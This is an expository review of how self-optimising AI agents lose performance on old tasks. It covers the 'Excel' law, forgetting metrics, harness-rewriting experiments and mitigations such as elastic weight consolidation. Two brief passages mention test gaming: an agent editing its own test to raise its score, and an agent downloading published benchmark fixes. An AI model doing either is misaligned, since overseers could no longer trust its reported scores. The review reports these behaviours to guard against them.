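# Preventing performance loss and forgetting in AI agents that optimise themselves

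## What the Excel law asks of an agent that changes itself

A self-evolving agent is an AI agent that uses its experience of tasks to change its own components and keeps the changes for later tasks. Suppose a coding agent's records show that it often hands in work without running the tests, so it adds a line to its instructions to run them before finishing. It then succeeds more often on most jobs, but on a project whose tests take six hours, it runs out of time on work that it used to complete.

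*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng et al., 2025) proposes three laws for such agents. The second, Excel, requires an agent to maintain or improve its performance on existing tasks while it adapts. Software engineers have long known that fixing one thing can break another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams that have no systematic tests and so discover their agents' faults only in production, "where fixing one failure creates others". These failures are harder to catch in a self-evolving agent, because the agent or a program that tunes it writes the fix, and perhaps nobody reads it.

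### The agent and its update cycle

An agent of this kind consists of a large language model and a harness around it. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration that govern how a model runs in a task environment. It includes the loop that controls when the model acts and stops, the tools the model can call, the text it receives at each step, the memory that lasts between sessions, and the permissions and logs. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are not part of the harness.

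In one cycle of self-optimisation, the current version of the agent works through a batch of tasks, and a test suite, a person or another language model scores the attempts. An optimiser, often a language model itself, reads the records, looks for the cause of the failures and proposes an update. A rule called the acceptance gate then determines whether to keep the update. If no update is accepted, the old version stays in service. Wei and colleagues also require that later runs load the accepted change and that the update mechanism remain available for the next round. Under their definition, adding entries to a log by a fixed rule does not count as self-evolution, but learning a reusable procedure can. They also keep the final scoring out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could edit its own test could raise its score without improving.

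Almost any part of the agent can change in this way. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, collect examples:

- **Prompts:** Promptbreeder keeps a population of prompts and breeds better ones from them.
- **Workflow:** AFlow searches for a better order of steps and a better division of labour among several agents.
- **Skills and tools:** Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, builds up a library of skills.
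- **Memory:** Mem0 adds facts to a long-term store, merges them, and deletes those that newer facts contradict.
- **Weights:** the Self-Challenging Agent sets itself programming problems and trains its model on the solutions that worked.

These parts depend on one another. Wei and colleagues point out that a change to shared context or scheduling can alter the inputs of unedited components, so checking only the edited part can miss the damage.

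Nothing in the cycle protects old tasks unless a designer builds the protection in. The objective that Gao and colleagues write down for a self-evolving agent makes this plain. They look for the updating strategy $f$ that maximises

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} U(\Pi_j, \mathcal{T}_j),$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the agent as it stands when it meets task $\mathcal{T}_j$, and $U$ is its score on that task. Each task enters the sum once, with the version of the agent that first met it. An agent that solves the first task and later loses the ability to do so scores exactly as well as one that keeps it, unless the same task comes round again.

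### Three laws in order of rank

Fang and colleagues modelled their laws on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and, like Asimov, ranked them. The first, Endure, requires an agent to maintain safety and stability during any modification. Under the second, Excel, the agent "must preserve or enhance existing task performance", subject to Endure. The third, Evolve, is subject to the first two and requires an agent to be able to optimise its own components autonomously as tasks, environments or resources change.

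Excel ranks below Endure and above Evolve. If an update stops an agent from leaking passwords, and some jobs then fail because they relied on the leak, Endure takes priority and the lost performance does not breach Excel. An update that enables a new kind of work by ruining an old one does breach Excel, however large the gain. An agent that never changed would satisfy Excel perfectly, and only Evolve, the lowest-ranked law, rules that out.

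When discussing safety tests, Fang and colleagues write that safe adaptation "must not degrade core task competence". Read strictly, this contradicts the priority they gave to Endure, but they probably mean it as a hope that designers can achieve both safety and competence.

They call the laws practical design constraints, but they give no formula or threshold for Excel and don't say which tasks count as existing. The second omission matters in ordinary use because tasks can become outdated. In one of their own examples, a customer-service agent's company changes its policies. The agent should then get worse at applying last year's refund rule, but a test that still rewards the old answer would wrongly count this as a loss, so someone has to maintain the list of tasks that the law protects.

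### Performance on average and task by task

The wording also doesn't specify whether performance should be judged overall or on each task. If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and an update fixes 12 of the 30 failures but breaks 5 of the 70 successes, the total rises to 77. The agent has then met the Excel law on average but broken it on five individual tasks.

Which reading is right depends a good deal on what the five tasks are. Few users will mind if they are unusual, unrelated tasks, but if they are all the invoices that the agent used to process, the accounts department can no longer rely on it, despite the total of 77. In the theoretical literature, *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) starts from the point that gains on failed tasks do not automatically preserve earlier successes, and Wei and colleagues show that even a statistically sound test of the average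 does "not ensure groupwise retention", meaning retention within each group of tasks. In engineering practice, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* lists guarding against regressions alongside forward progress as a purpose of evaluation. A regression here is a failure after an update on a task that the agent solved before it.

A strict task-by-task rule can also reject an agent that has improved overall. *SEAGym* (2026), a test environment for self-evolving agents, runs saved versions of an agent, or snapshots, on the same 80 tasks. In one comparison, the final snapshot solved 38 tasks that an earlier one had failed, and failed one that the earlier one had solved. The earlier snapshot was saved when a faulty update had crippled the agent's runtime. A rule that tolerates no loss would reject the repaired agent because of a single task. A workable version of the law probably lies between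 the two readings, with a separate check on each group of tasks that users care about and a small stated allowance for loss.

An agent's results also vary from run to run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and because web pages and other surroundings change. An agent that always solves 50 of the 100 tasks, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 40 half the time has an expected score of 70. If it runs twice with no update in between, about 10 of the first run's successes will fail the second time, and about 10 of the failures will succeed. Those 10 new failures are more than the five broken tasks in the example above.

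One failure therefore does not prove a regression. The task-by-task reading makes sense only if it means that the agent's chance of solving each old task must not fall, and repeated runs can estimate that chance. If an agent solves a task nine times in ten, three independent runs will all fail by chance only once in a thousand times, so three failures in a row are decent evidence of a regression, while a single failure is very weak evidence. Wei and colleagues note that extra runs reduce this noise but do not add tasks, so running ten tasks a hundred times each still measures performance on only ten tasks. Some acceptance gates apply a formal statistical test, while others rely on a single run. Repeated runs cost money, and Gao and colleagues observe that some benchmarks use so few that they may miss the variation altogether.

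### Regression, forgetting and backward transfer

Forgetting, unlike a regression, happens over a sequence of updates, and it can build up from losses that no single check would catch. Wei and colleagues express this as a sum. If each update may raise the agent's failure rate on an old group of tasks by up to a set limit, the total increase can reach the sum of those limits. Even with a limit of one percentage point per update, twenty updates can raise the failure rate by twenty points.

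The loss can also come quickly. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026), agents that had adapted to SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software bugs to fix, lost nearly all their ability on it within five rounds of adapting to a different coding benchmark. Researchers call such a large loss catastrophic forgetting. The term comes from work on neural networks, where training on a new task overwrites weights that the old task needed. Researchers developed methods to reduce this forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. A harness stores much of what it has learned as text and code, which a designer can save and restore, but new instructions can still contradict old ones within the same prompt.

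Both cases reflect the stability-plasticity dilemma. A learner needs stability to preserve what it knows and plasticity to learn something new, and measures that strengthen one tend to weaken the other. In Fang and colleagues' terms, Excel mostly requires stability and Evolve requires plasticity. They rank Excel higher, so they favour stability, at least in principle.

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer, the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced the standard formula. The learner meets $T$ tasks in order, and after each one the experimenter tests it on all of them. Let $R_{i,j}$ be its accuracy on task $j$ just after it has learned task $i$. Then

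$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

For each task except the last, the formula takes the final accuracy and subtracts the accuracy just after learning that task. It then averages the differences. For an agent, a "task" can be a whole type of work with many test cases. The table gives invented results for three such types.

| Snapshot | Bug fixing | Data analysis | Web search |
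|---|---|---|---|
| After adapting to bug fixing | 0.80 | – | – |
| After adapting to data analysis | 0.84 | 0.70 | – |
| After adapting to web search | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Bug fixing ends 0.20 below its starting value of 0.80, and data analysis ends 0.04 above its starting value of 0.70. Backward transfer is therefore (−0.20 + 0.04) / 2 = −0.08. The negative sign means net forgetting, but backward transfer relies on the average reading again, so its modest size hides the loss of a quarter of the agent's original accuracy at fixing bugs.

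Gao and colleagues also use a second formula, which subtracts the final accuracy on each earlier task from the best accuracy the agent reached on it, then averages the differences. Here bug fixing peaked at 0.84 and fell by 0.24, while data analysis ended at its peak and counts as zero, so the average forgetting is 0.12. With this formula, gains on one task cannot cancel losses on another, although averaging still dilutes the losses.

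Neither number means much alone. A frozen agent has a backward transfer of zero, apart from noise, and so does an agent that learned each task badly and had little to forget. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment on recognising rotated handwritten digits, a separate small network for each rotation forgot nothing but reached an average accuracy of only 0.56. They advise preferring the model with higher backward transfer when average accuracy is similar. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), which tests agents while their harnesses change, includes some adaptation methods that improved retention on earlier tasks but made the agents worse at new ones. An overall score can hide that loss.

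### Two surveys on what makes the law hard to keep

Fang and colleagues list three open problems under Excel, and forgetting is not among them. The first is evaluation in fields such as biomedicine and law, where the correct answer is often missing or disputed. Engineers who cannot reliably score an agent's work on old tasks cannot show that it still does them well. The second is balancing effectiveness and efficiency, since optimising large groups of agents improves results but adds computing cost, delay and instability. The wording of the Excel law is unclear on whether an update that keeps every score but triples the bill preserves performance. The third is that optimised prompts and arrangements of agents often transfer poorly from one language model to another. This problem is the closest to forgetting, because replacing the underlying model can make an agent fail at tasks it used to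 do well, even if the harness stays the same.

Fang and colleagues do consider time in their survey. When discussing agent memory, they address forgetting and describe MemoryBank, a system that periodically revisits past knowledge to retain it. They also criticise most evaluations for assessing an agent at a single moment, and they call for benchmarks that follow it through its whole life. But they make that call in a discussion of safety, and the properties they want to follow are safety, alignment and robustness. They never propose retesting an agent on its old tasks after each update, which is the most direct check on Excel.

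Gao and colleagues give retention much more prominence, making it one of their five goals for evaluating self-evolving agents, beside adaptivity, generalisation, efficiency and safety. They judge it the most underserved of the five, and their catalogue supports this. Only three of its 34 benchmarks have retention as a stated goal, and two of those test an agent's memory of long conversations or stories. Even the Minecraft agent they use to illustrate good long-term evaluation came without figures for forgetting or backward transfer. In their view, the main obstacle is that the vast majority of benchmarks reset the agent between tasks. A reset discards the agent's changes, so their effect on earlier tasks can't be tested.

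## Experiments and field reports that track old tasks while the agent changes

In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Zhang and Li let a coding agent adapt to one kind of work, moved it to another, and then returned it to the first. They used two optimisers, AHE and Meta-Harness, which change only the harness.

### Two optimisers that rewrite a harness

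*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AHE, which stores the prompt, tools, memory and other parts of the harness as separate files so that it can undo an edit to one without changing the rest. In each round, the agent attempts every task at least twice. A debugging agent reads the records of these attempts and reports why each task succeeded or failed. A second agent uses the reports to edit the files, and must record which failing tasks it expects each edit to fix and which working tasks the edit may break. After the next round, AHE compares these predictions with the results and reverses edits that did not work. At the end, it returns the harness with the best average score.

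AHE has the editing agent forecast regressions, but the forecasts are poor. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, the agent predicted 51.4% of the fixes but only 11.1% of the regressions. Random guesses would have caught 5.4% of the regressions. The average score still rose from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave their optimiser more freedom. A coding agent has access to a folder with the code, scores and full records of every harness tried so far. It searches the folder, works out what went wrong and writes a new harness, which can be a small edit or a complete rewrite. Meta-Harness tests the result, adds it to the folder and repeats. At the end it returns the Pareto frontier: the harnesses that no other candidate matches on every measure and beats on at least one. The measures might be accuracy and the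 amount of text that the model has to read. With a single measure, Meta-Harness looks for the harness $H$ with the highest expected score,

$$\max_{H}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\,s(H, x)\,\bigr],$$

where $s(H, x)$ is the score of one attempt at task $x$, and $x$ comes from the current range of tasks. Once bug repairs drop out of that range, a harness that can no longer repair anything pays no penalty.

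### What happened after the switch

Zhao, Zhang and Li began with Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness with a core of about 100 lines of Python, and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. They drew 50 bug-repair tasks from SWE-Bench, 50 test-writing tasks from SWT-Bench and 30 new-feature tasks from FeatureBench. In a test-writing task, the agent receives a bug report and must write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code. The optimiser first adapted the harness to one task type. The researchers then optimised the best harness from that stage for five rounds on a second type and retested the result on the first.

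In the first stage, AHE raised the agent's bug-repair score from 82% to 96%, Meta-Harness raised it to 94%, and both reached 100% on test writing. After five further rounds on test writing, the agent lost 100% of its repair performance under AHE and 98% under Meta-Harness. Five rounds on feature writing did less damage, with losses of 29% under AHE and 66% under Meta-Harness. The 66% loss took the repair score from 94% to 32%, far below the 82% the agent scored before any adaptation.

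Zhao, Zhang and Li suggest that related tasks interfere less with each other. They count repair and feature writing as related because both require changes to a program's source code, while test writing does not. But under Meta-Harness, feature writing reduced test-writing performance from 100% to 62%, a smaller loss than it caused to repair. Relatedness may matter, but six directions and two optimisers are too few to show that it does.

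The scores before the switch are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each harness on the tasks that had driven its updates and then picked the best one. That might explain a drop of a few points on retesting, but not a drop of sixty.

### How one check blocked every repair

To find the causes, the researchers compared each harness before and after the second stage, analysed 520 records of attempts, and classified the failures on tasks the agent had previously solved. Verification conflicts, in which a check or reminder written for the new tasks is wrong for the old ones, accounted for 87.1% of these failures. Workflow conflicts, in which the harness imposes a procedure that suits only the new tasks, accounted for 8.2%, and conflicts over time and step budgets for 0.6%. The rest fitted no type. The percentages pool all six directions, so they probably reflect mainly the directions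 that collapsed completely.

Because a rare conflict can still be serious, the researchers added a typical edit of each type to AHE's best repair harness and reran the repairs.

| Edit added to the repair harness | Repairs solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 246 s |
| Verification | 0% | 416 s |
| Workflow | 66% | 822 s |
| Budget | 96% | 440 s |

The verification edit came from the switch to test writing. It added a check that rejected any submission that changed files other than tests. This makes sense for test writing, where the agent shouldn't alter the program, but repairing a bug requires altering it. The harness would therefore reject every bug fix, even a correct one.

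The prompt changed in the same direction. Its new instructions were to write a test, confirm that the test failed before a fix and passed after it, and then undo the fix. An agent that followed these steps on a repair task would remove its own working fix.

Unlike forgetting in a neural network, this loss is easy to reverse. The model had lost none of its ability to fix bugs, and in the injection test, removing one edit would restore the 96%.

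The workflow edit came from the switch to feature writing. It blocked network commands such as pip, curl and git, and it made the agent take many exploratory steps that repairs did not need. Part of the 30-point loss may be due to the network block, because SWE-Bench's bugs come from public projects and an agent with network access can sometimes download the published fix. The budget edit did not change the score but made the agent take 79% longer, which a test of accuracy would not detect.

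Meta-Harness did once find a way to serve both task types. When the researchers left SWT-Bench's prompts unchanged, it added a branch to the harness that required the agent to submit a test file if the task called for tests, and source code otherwise. But the harness recognised test-writing tasks by stock phrases that all SWT-Bench prompts share, so a user's request that was worded differently could have triggered the wrong branch.

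Zhao, Zhang and Li paraphrased the prompts for the main experiment, and branches based on fixed wording no longer appeared. The paraphrasing may partly explain the near-total loss of repair performance. It was a reasonable choice, since users don't write to a template, but such branches might work well in a product where each type of job arrives through its own form or command.

### Tasks lost while the average rises

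*SEAGym*, from June 2026, tested AHE under gentler conditions, with the agent regularly returning to old tasks. The 80 training tasks combined Terminal-Bench 2 tasks with maths and physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions. The agent went through all 80 five times, with an update after every 20.

The agent solved 34 tasks in a replay of its starting snapshot, and 38, 37, 42, 6 and 43 in replays of the next five. The count fell to 6 because AHE had added code that inserted reminders into the agent's conversation as plain text, while the software running the agent required text in a structured block. As a result, 66 of the 80 attempts ended in errors. The last update of the run corrected the format.

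Between the first and last snapshots, the agent gained 13 tasks and lost 4. The benchmark's main forgetting score is nevertheless zero, because it compares only averages:

$$\mathrm{FR} = \max\bigl(0,\; \mathrm{Perf}(A_0) - \mathrm{Perf}(A_T)\bigr) = \max\left(0,\; \tfrac{34}{80} - \tfrac{43}{80}\right) = 0.$$

Here $A_0$ is the first snapshot and $A_T$ is the last. The researchers also define a separate rate for lost tasks, which is 4 of the original 34, or 12%.

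Even the figure of four is uncertain, because the agent attempted each task only once per snapshot. The agent solved one of the four tasks, then failed it, then solved it again before the crash, and failed it at the end. An agent that solves the task half the time could easily produce that pattern. Another task looks more like a real regression, because the agent solved it on the first four snapshots and its attempts on the last two ended in errors.

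The researchers also varied how many tasks AHE examined before each update. The table gives the results on 55 held-out tasks.

| Tasks per update | Number of updates | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 38.2% | 23.6% |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0% | 49.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| 80 | 5 | 41.8% | 25.5% |

*SEAGym* attributes this pattern to the optimiser's limited capacity for analysis. AHE used 3 to 4 million tokens per update regardless of batch size, so with 80 tasks per batch it had few tokens to analyse each one. With 10 tasks per batch, each update relied on narrow evidence, and AHE made twice as many updates as with 20, which gave it twice as many chances to break something. In the 10-task run, one update used a setting that the harness code did not accept, so none of the next ten tasks could start.

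Each row is a single run, though, and the four "before" scores differ by up to 3.6 points even though they all come from the same unmodified agent. The small gain at 40 tasks per update may therefore be noise. The two large falls are much less likely to be, but only repeated runs could show that 20 tasks per update is best.

When only HLE questions drove the updates, the agent improved for three passes and then finished at zero on every test set, again because of badly formatted reminders. The researchers think the mixed run recovered because its evidence was more varied. A crash that affects both command-line work and exam questions is easier to recognise as a fault in shared code. The mixed run would also have ended with a broken agent if it had stopped one pass earlier. Returning the best-scoring harness instead of the latest, as AHE's own procedure does, would have avoided both outcomes.

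A change of model can also undo an adaptation. A harness that AHE developed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised GLM-5.1's score on the 55 held-out tasks by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. A harness developed with GPT-5.4 lowered GLM-5.1's score by 7.3 points. Each of these differences amounts to only two to four tasks. On 80 computer science and engineering questions that were not used in the updates, the DeepSeek harness lowered GPT-5.4's score by 8.8 points, and the harness developed with GPT-5.4 lowered it by 7.5.

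Lin and colleagues reported better transfer with AHE, with gains of 5.1 to 10.1 points on three other model families, but they measured these gains on the same tasks that had driven the updates. The edits in *SEAGym* may explain why transfer is unreliable. GLM-5.1 tended to keep researching without writing the required file, so AHE added reminders to act, which do little for a model without that tendency.

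### Rare large losses and rules that no longer hold

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different team from AHE's) tracks individual capabilities in a simulated market. Its benchmark, EvoPathBench, gives a trading agent five learning episodes and lets it update its memory or written skills after each one. In the retention test, the first two episodes teach one market pattern, such as a persistent trend, and the next three involve other patterns. The researchers test the agent on the same held-out episode before and after those three, and compare it with an agent that does not learn.

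Even the agent that learned nothing did worse the second time in 23.6% of cases, which measures the background variation. SkillOpt, a method that edits a skill document and keeps edits that raise the average score on practice cases, declined slightly less often, in 20.8% of cases. But its declines were larger, averaging 5.6 points on the trading score against 3.1 for the agent that learned nothing. In the worst tenth of cases, the average loss was 12.7 points for SkillOpt and 7.5 for the agent that learned nothing.

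SkillBoost, which also limits how many practice cases may get worse, gained an average of 0.9 points on the old pattern but declined in 21.3% of cases. These declines matter more to someone who deploys a single agent than they do in the average, because that agent has only one history of updates.

EvoPathBench also tests cases where the agent should abandon what it learned. Three episodes follow one rule, and the next two reverse it. None of the nine methods adapted reliably. Some did better than others on average, but no improvement remained statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

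In one update, SkillBoost tested its candidate skill documents on three tasks from before the market reversal and one from after it. One candidate gained 12.1 points on the new task but lost an average of 2.9 on the old ones. Another gained an average of 5.3 on the old tasks but lost 8.9 on the new one. SkillBoost rejected both because it requires that fewer than a quarter of the cases get worse, and each candidate did worse on at least one of the four. A rule based only on the average across all four tasks would have picked the second candidate, which was the wrong choice for the current market.

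As with last year's refund rule, both interpretations of the Excel law are wrong here if the three old tasks stay on the protected list. The scores alone cannot show whether the agent has lost a useful skill or dropped an obsolete rule.

### Three changes to a deployed coding agent

Harness changes have also lowered quality in a product people use every day. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes. Anthropic's staff made all three, not the agent, but an optimiser could make very similar edits.

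On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After the complaints, staff ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

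An earlier change, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. The remaining change lowered the default for how long the model reasons, deliberately trading some quality for speed. Anthropic reversed it when users objected.

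The 3% drop would be hard to detect with the methods described above, because on 50 tasks it amounts to one or two extra failures, well within the usual variation between runs. Users' complaints were also hard to interpret at first, since each change affected different sessions at different times. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually releasing any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. An agent that updates itself after every 20 tasks would have to pay for such evaluations at each update, or update less often.

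### Optimisers with no reason to protect old tasks

Small samples are enough to show the largest effects in these experiments. A drop from 96% to zero on 50 tasks is too large to be chance, and the injected check explains it. Smaller differences are much less certain. AHE retained more repair performance than Meta-Harness after the switch to features, but that result comes from one model and a small set of tasks. A stronger model might also have written a branch that recognised test-writing tasks by their meaning.

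Zhao, Zhang and Li expect forgetting between two task types to carry over to longer sequences, but they did not test any. The order of tasks can greatly affect results. When Lin and colleagues gave trading agents the same five episodes in reverse order, SkillOpt went from 5.6 points above the agent that learned nothing to 3.9 points below it.

The most important limit of these experiments is that old tasks no longer counted towards the score of either AHE or Meta-Harness after the switch, and the researchers describe no instruction to protect them. Banning changes to source code makes sense when an optimiser is given only test-writing tasks. The experiments therefore show that an agent can lose nearly all its old successes in the worst case when nothing protects them, but they leave open how much of that loss is avoidable. In *SEAGym*, where old tasks kept returning as material for updates,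 the final agent had lost only 4 of its 34 original successes. The tasks and the starting harness were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to think an optimiser can retain much more when old tasks still count.

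## Theory and trials of continual-learning methods

The most direct way to prevent a system from forgetting old tasks is to keep training it on them. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another, have long looked for an alternative because the store of old examples grows with every task.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation. In a large network, many settings of the weights perform a task equally well. A network that has learned task A can therefore probably learn task B without moving far from its current weights. While the network trains on B, the method adds a penalty for moving:

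$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i \left(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\right)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss, or error, on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after task A. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how sharply the loss on A curves upwards as weight $i$ moves. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its value after task A, and pulls hardest on the weights to which the loss on A is most sensitive.

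The method depends on the springs differing in stiffness. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Equally stiff springs preserved more of task A but left the network too little freedom to learn task B, while springs weighted by $F_i$ allowed it to learn both. The researchers also trained agents on ten Atari games in alternation, scoring each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level). Without the penalty, the total score across all ten games stayed below 1. With it, agents learned to play several games, although they also had a short-term store of recent play for each game.

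### What an update costs the old tasks

*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) extends this idea from weights to workflows, skills and memory. Its method, Capability-Preserving Evolution (CPE), adds to the new-task loss a penalty for disturbing whatever supported the old tasks.

Their Proposition 1 describes an update without the penalty. Suppose that the agent is at a minimum of its old-task loss, where no small change would improve it. The update takes a step of size $\eta$ against $g$, the gradient of the new-task loss. The old-task loss then rises by about

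$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g^\top H g,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old-task loss, which describes how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Take an agent with two weights, $H = \mathrm{diag}(10,\, 0.1)$ and $\eta = 0.1$. If $g$ has length one and lies along the first axis, the old tasks lose ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05. If it lies along the second axis, they lose only 0.0005. Two steps of the same size can thus differ a hundredfold in the damage they do.

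Proposition 2 adds a bound on the damage when the penalty applies. The penalty for an update $\Delta$ is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^\top M \Delta$, where the matrix $M$ sets the price of moving in each direction. If $H$ is no larger than $cM$ in any direction, for some constant $c$, the old-task loss rises by at most about

$$\frac{c}{2\lambda^2}\; g^\top M^{-1} g.$$

Doubling $\lambda$ therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. To continue the example, let $M$ equal $H$, let $\lambda$ be 100, and let the new-task loss be linear with gradient $g = (1, 1)$. The penalised update moves 0.001 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. It lowers the new-task loss by 0.101 and raises the old-task loss by 0.0005. An ordinary gradient step that lowers the new-task loss by the same amount moves about 0.05 along both axes and raises the old-task loss by 0.013, about 25 times as much. But a larger $\lambda$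 also shortens the whole step, so the agent learns the new task more slowly.

### Where the theory holds

Both results assume that the agent starts at a minimum of the loss on its old tasks. An agent that still fails many of those tasks may not be at a minimum. The change in old-task loss then includes a first-order term, which can be positive or negative and usually dominates for small steps, so learning a new task may improve performance on the old ones.

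Proposition 2 also holds only if $M$ covers every direction that the old tasks depend on. In their test on model weights, Yu and colleagues estimate $M$ from 100 samples and ignore interactions between weights. If the estimate gives an important weight a value of zero, that weight can change without penalty and the bound fails.

A workflow written in text has no gradient or second derivative, and a single edit to it can be a large step. In the experiments by Zhao, Zhang and Li, adding one check cut an agent's repair score from 96% to zero. Yu and colleagues protect workflows, skills and memory with instructions and rules, so their theory applies to these three components only by analogy. It supports a sensible preference for updates that leave old material alone, but its bound gives no guarantee for these components.

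### Four safeguards and their results

The table gives scores on earlier tasks after the agent had adapted to later ones. For skills and weights, the scores are for the first subject in each sequence.

| Component | Model | Earlier tasks | Without CPE | With CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | GPT-5.1 | Simple customer service | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow | GPT-5 nano | Simple customer service | 46.8% | 55.7% |
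| Skills | GPT-5 nano | Algebra | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Skills | GPT-4o mini | Algebra | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Weights | Qwen3-0.6B | Anatomy | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Weights | Llama3.2-3B | Anatomy | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory | Average of two models | Three maths topics | 81.6% | 83.3% |

For workflows, Yu and colleagues used EvoAgentX, in which a language model rewrites the workflow after reading records of failed attempts. They built a workflow on simple tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, then evolved two copies of it on complex tasks. They protected one copy by also giving the language model a summary of what had made the original workflow succeed: its main objectives, its output rules and the mistakes it avoided. With GPT-5.1, the protected copy did better on complex tasks too, scoring 33.4% against the other copy's 23.9%.

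The unprotected copy had accumulated extra validation steps. Each could be a reasonable response to a failure on a complex task, but together they made the workflow reject valid actions that were unusual. This resembles the verification conflicts that Zhao, Zhang and Li found in coding agents.

The test sets were small, and each workflow was evaluated once. With GPT-5.1, the scores correspond to solving 35 of 68 simple tasks with protection and 27 without. If the two workflows were equally good, a gap that large would arise in about one comparison in six. The gain on complex tasks, from 30 to 48 out of 145, is harder to attribute to chance, but 16 of the 18 additional tasks solved came from the retailer.

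These results also compare two methods without measuring how much either one forgot. Measuring this would require the original workflow's score on the simple tasks, before any complex ones. The appendix charts the evolution and describes a decline, but its text and tables don't give a starting score, so the unprotected workflow's 41.8% could represent a large loss, a small one or none.

In the test of skills, the agent stored up to 30 skills as written procedures and worked through algebra, geometry and number theory in turn. When the bank was full, the unprotected version deleted the skills it used least, so procedures for the current topic gradually displaced earlier ones. CPE merged similar skills to free up space and protected those that had proved useful. It raised scores by 0.3 to 2.6 points. The largest gains were in number theory, which came last, so no later topic could displace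 its skills. Gains in geometry were below half a point.

The test on weights is the only one where the equations apply directly, because the safeguard is elastic weight consolidation itself. Two small models answered medical exam questions in anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry, training in each subject on the explanations that had led them to correct answers. This training data covered only the current subject, so it did not refresh the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues report that unprotected models steadily lost accuracy on earlier subjects, but the elastic weight consolidation penalty improved final scores by only 0.1 to 1.4 points. The smaller model scored 29.4% on anatomy, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so it had little knowledge to lose. The test was also mild, with one pass over at most 1,000 questions per subject, whereas an agent might retrain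 itself for months.

Only the memory component has a reported score from before the new tasks. The agent, which kept written strategy notes, averaged 83.9% on three maths topics before it moved on to geometry. Updating the notes without protection lowered that average by 2.3 points. CPE, which protects notes that have repeatedly proved useful, reduced the loss to 0.7 points. The difference between the two methods is 20 correct answers out of 1,200.

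Even without protection, the loss is far smaller than the near-total losses in coding agents, probably because strategy notes only supplement a model that can already solve most of these problems.

### How repeated rewriting erases detail

The notes in the memory test followed the design of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a language model can rewrite all its notes at every step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of such a rewrite on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps such as email and music players. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no notes. The researchers call this context collapse.

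The proposed remedy, ACE, stores the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or harmed. After each task, one language model extracts the lessons and another writes them up as new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the collection and removes duplicates, so no model has to reproduce the old entries to keep them. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, ACE completed 76.2% with these small edits and 67.3% without them. The longer notes more than doubled the amount of text the model had to read, although caching cut most of the added cost.

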